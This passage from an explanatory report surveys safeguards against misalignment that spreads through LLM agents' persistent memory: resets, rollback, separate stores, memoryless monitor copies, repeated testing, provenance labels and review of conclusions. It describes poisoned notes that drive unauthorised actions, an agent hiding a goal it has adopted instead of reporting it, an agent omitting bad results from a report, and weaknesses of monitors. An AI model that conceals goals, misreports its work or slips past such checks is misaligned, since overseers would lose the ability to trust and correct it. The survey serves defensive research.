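Wiping the files too would close this route, but it would also delete a coding agent's work. Even if the files are kept, a reset makes the agent lose everything it would have remembered, including how to do its job faster.

### Returning to the initial state

Mallen listed most of the other safeguards for Redwood Research in 2025, but he had not tested them. He started from the fact that developers still have the agent as they released it, so they can go back to that version if memory has made the agent misaligned.

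If an agent's weights are fixed, restoring its starting memory M_0 restores the behaviour that the developers tested, provided that the reset covers everything the scaffold loads. Fine-tuning on bad data is harder to undo, because deleting the data doesn't repair the model and the developer needs a saved copy of the old weights. But resetting the memory doesn't change the model's own dispositions. OpenAI's agents had a new message board within about two days of restarting on a clean system.

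A full reset to remove one bad note also erases all the good ones. *ChronoMem* (2026) presents software that saves successive versions of an agent's memory and restores one of them when a user describes in ordinary words what to undo. This loses less than a full reset, but it still discards every good note written since that version. Deleting only the bad note keeps the others, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* points out that summaries and other records derived from that note also have to be repaired, and that the repair covers only the ones somebody finds.

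*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a case where both methods failed. An agent had to name a button on a web page, and its memory contained the wrong label in three places: the original record, an observation drawn from it and a short answer. Deleting the bad entries led to a wrong answer, and a full reset led to a different wrong answer because it also removed useful context. The agent got the label right only when the repair reran the original lookup and replaced all three entries. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the method, but many deletions will similarly leave an agent without the correct information. For example, after someone deletes the false note about TPS reports, the office agent still needs to find the right folder.

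### Separate stores and copies without memory

Mallen also suggested giving groups of sessions separate memory stores, so that a bad note in one group can't reach the others. In the office example, R is 0.01 times the number of sessions that load a note, so spread dies out if the groups are small enough to keep that number below 100. Clearing each memory store every 200 sessions would have about the same effect, because a note written at a random moment would last for 100 sessions on average.

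Keeping separate memory stores is still only a proposal for memory that lasts over months, although in work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, ideas spread poorly through a team when the infected agent could reach only one teammate. The drawback is that four offices with separate stores each have to discover the same folder for themselves, and a warning that an agent writes in one office never reaches the other three.

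A copy of the agent without its memory can give a second opinion on the agent's actions, and Mallen suggests using one as a monitor. The copy has the same weights but none of the notes, so a belief that exists only in the notes can't influence it. The closest evidence comes from Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5, in which fresh copies recognised most of the tool results as real, while the agent almost never did. Anthropic did the analysis afterwards, on results it had selected for the purpose, so it doesn't show how well a live monitor would work.

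The copy's lack of memory is also a weakness. When the office agent sends a contract to an unfamiliar address, a copy that doesn't know the client has moved may raise a false alarm. It may also miss a real problem, such as a payment that looks ordinary to anyone who hasn't read about last month's dispute. Giving the copy the relevant notes would fix this but would expose it to the same beliefs. Mallen adds that a separate monitor costs more to run, because it can't reuse the agent's computation, and a copy will share any fault in the weights.

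He also considered asking the agent whether its memory shows signs of a spreading goal. This takes little effort, but an agent that has come to agree with the goal may choose not to report it.

### Repeated tests during deployment

Developers could repeat their alignment tests while the agent is in use. A test in month six can use the memory the agent has built up by then, which doesn't exist before release. Testers could also run continuation evaluations on that memory.

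Repeated testing works as a research method. Zhao and colleagues tested their household agents after every 20 tasks and saw the attack success rate rise early and stay up. Routine testing as a safeguard is still a proposal, and it could be expensive, since running 100 test requests after every 20 tasks means five test requests per real task. An operator could test less often, or only after large changes to the memory, but would then notice problems later. Mallen also expects the people who know how to run such tests to be busy with the next model.

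The operator has to run the tests on a copy of the agent and discard any notes the copy writes. Otherwise the agent would save its refusals of the test requests, and in the study by Zhao and colleagues, saved refusals made agents refuse harmless work.

### Records of where a note came from

Researchers have tested records of origin more thoroughly than most of these measures, with good results for the problem they address. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the problem Zhan and colleagues measured, in which claims gain authority when a model summarises them. The platform attaches a source label to each memory, and the model that writes the memory can't change the label. A claim that draws on several sources gets the authority of the least trusted one. Before the agent acts, a fixed program compares the labels with the risk of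 the action. Reading needs very little authority, while spending money, changing passwords or affecting anything outside the system needs a recorded confirmation from the user.

When Qwen2.5 14B wrote the memories, agents without a defence took the unauthorised action in 93.3% of the invented test cases, and a filter for malicious prompts made no difference. With the platform's labels and the check, agents took no unauthorised high-risk actions and still carried out actions that the user had confirmed. These results assume that the labels are correct.

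The drawback is that the agent has to ask the user more often. If it learns a client's new address from an email, it can remember the address, but it needs the user's confirmation before sending anything there.

Xu and colleagues designed the system to guard against outsiders. Das and colleagues argue that records of origin protect much less against an agent's own bad conclusions, because a trusted agent wrote them down in a session the user had authorised. An operator could treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, but Das and colleagues expect this to make agents considerably less useful. Xu and colleagues' rules may offer a middle ground. Under them, an agent's own inference doesn't count as confirmation from the user, so a note alone couldn't authorise deleting a folder. But if a note leads the agent to leave bad results out of a report, there is no risky tool call for the program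 to stop.

### Reviewing conclusions before the agent keeps them

To address the problem he raised, Herd proposes in *System 2 alignment* that a fresh instance of the model review important decisions, including changes to goals and memory, before they take effect. The review would check, among other things, whether an update changes the agent's beliefs in a way that might alter its effective alignment, such as a new view of who counts as a person. The effort would scale with the importance of the decision, so a note about a folder would need almost no review. The idea goes back to his *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment*.

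Herd wants a separate reviewer because an agent that asks itself whether it really wants to carry out a plan will usually say yes, for the same reasons it made the plan. He thinks developers would build such reviews anyway to prevent expensive mistakes, so adapting them for safety would take little extra work.

Nobody has measured Herd's version, and he says he doesn't know whether it would work. Das and colleagues' screen is similar, but their reviewer saw only a single note, whereas Herd's could also examine the agent's goals and the reasoning behind the conclusion. This extra information should help in the refund example, where the evidence settles the question. It would help less with a conclusion about who counts as a person, because a message from a finance director couldn't settle that. Herd also worries that people would do external reviews sloppily and get a false sense of security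 from them. He has no good solution for when the agent resumes the line of thought that led to a rejected conclusion.

Das and colleagues propose a permission system that checks, just before an agent acts, whether its current task justifies the action. For example, preparing work for release doesn't require deleting the team's wiki, whatever the agent's notes contain. They also suggest training agents to treat inherited instructions as claims to reconsider. Neither proposal has been tested, and both would slow down an agent following a legitimate standing instruction unrelated to its current task.

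### What forgetting costs

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes an assistant that forgets what it has learned. Every Monday it works out the layout of the same codebase again, rereads the same introduction and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. An operator who resets an agent on a schedule accepts some of this repetition to keep the agent closer to the one the developers tested.

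A simple model shows how to weigh the two. Let c be the cost of relearning after each reset, and suppose that the expected harm per session grows by h with every session since the last one. With a reset every T sessions, the average cost per session is

C = c/T + hT/2

which is lowest when T = √(2c/h). If relearning takes the equivalent of 200 minutes and h is 0.01 minutes, the best interval is 200 sessions, at a cost of 2 minutes per session. If harm builds up four times as fast, the best interval is 100 sessions and the cost doubles.

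The model assumes that harm grows steadily, as it would if a bad note slowly spread, but the loss of safety that Zhao and colleagues measured came early and then mostly levelled off. An agent with that pattern would spend most of each 200-session cycle at the higher rate of harm. Resets frequent enough to prevent this would leave the agent with almost nothing of what it had learned.

A reset may also delete memories that are useful for safety. Lin and colleagues point out that once a memory of a safety limit is gone, later versions of the agent have no record that the limit existed, and a person has to restore it. In Das and colleagues' long runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped obeying a malicious note because an earlier session had saved a warning about it. A complete reset would have removed both the note and the warning, but a reset that cleared the memory and missed a copy of the note in some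 file would have left the agent with the note and no warning.

An operator could instead wipe the memory and restore only the notes that someone has checked. A note giving the location of the TPS folder would survive, since anyone can check it by opening the folder. Notes that summarise months of judgment are much harder to check, and they may include both the most valuable things the agent has learned and the ones most likely to have changed its alignment.
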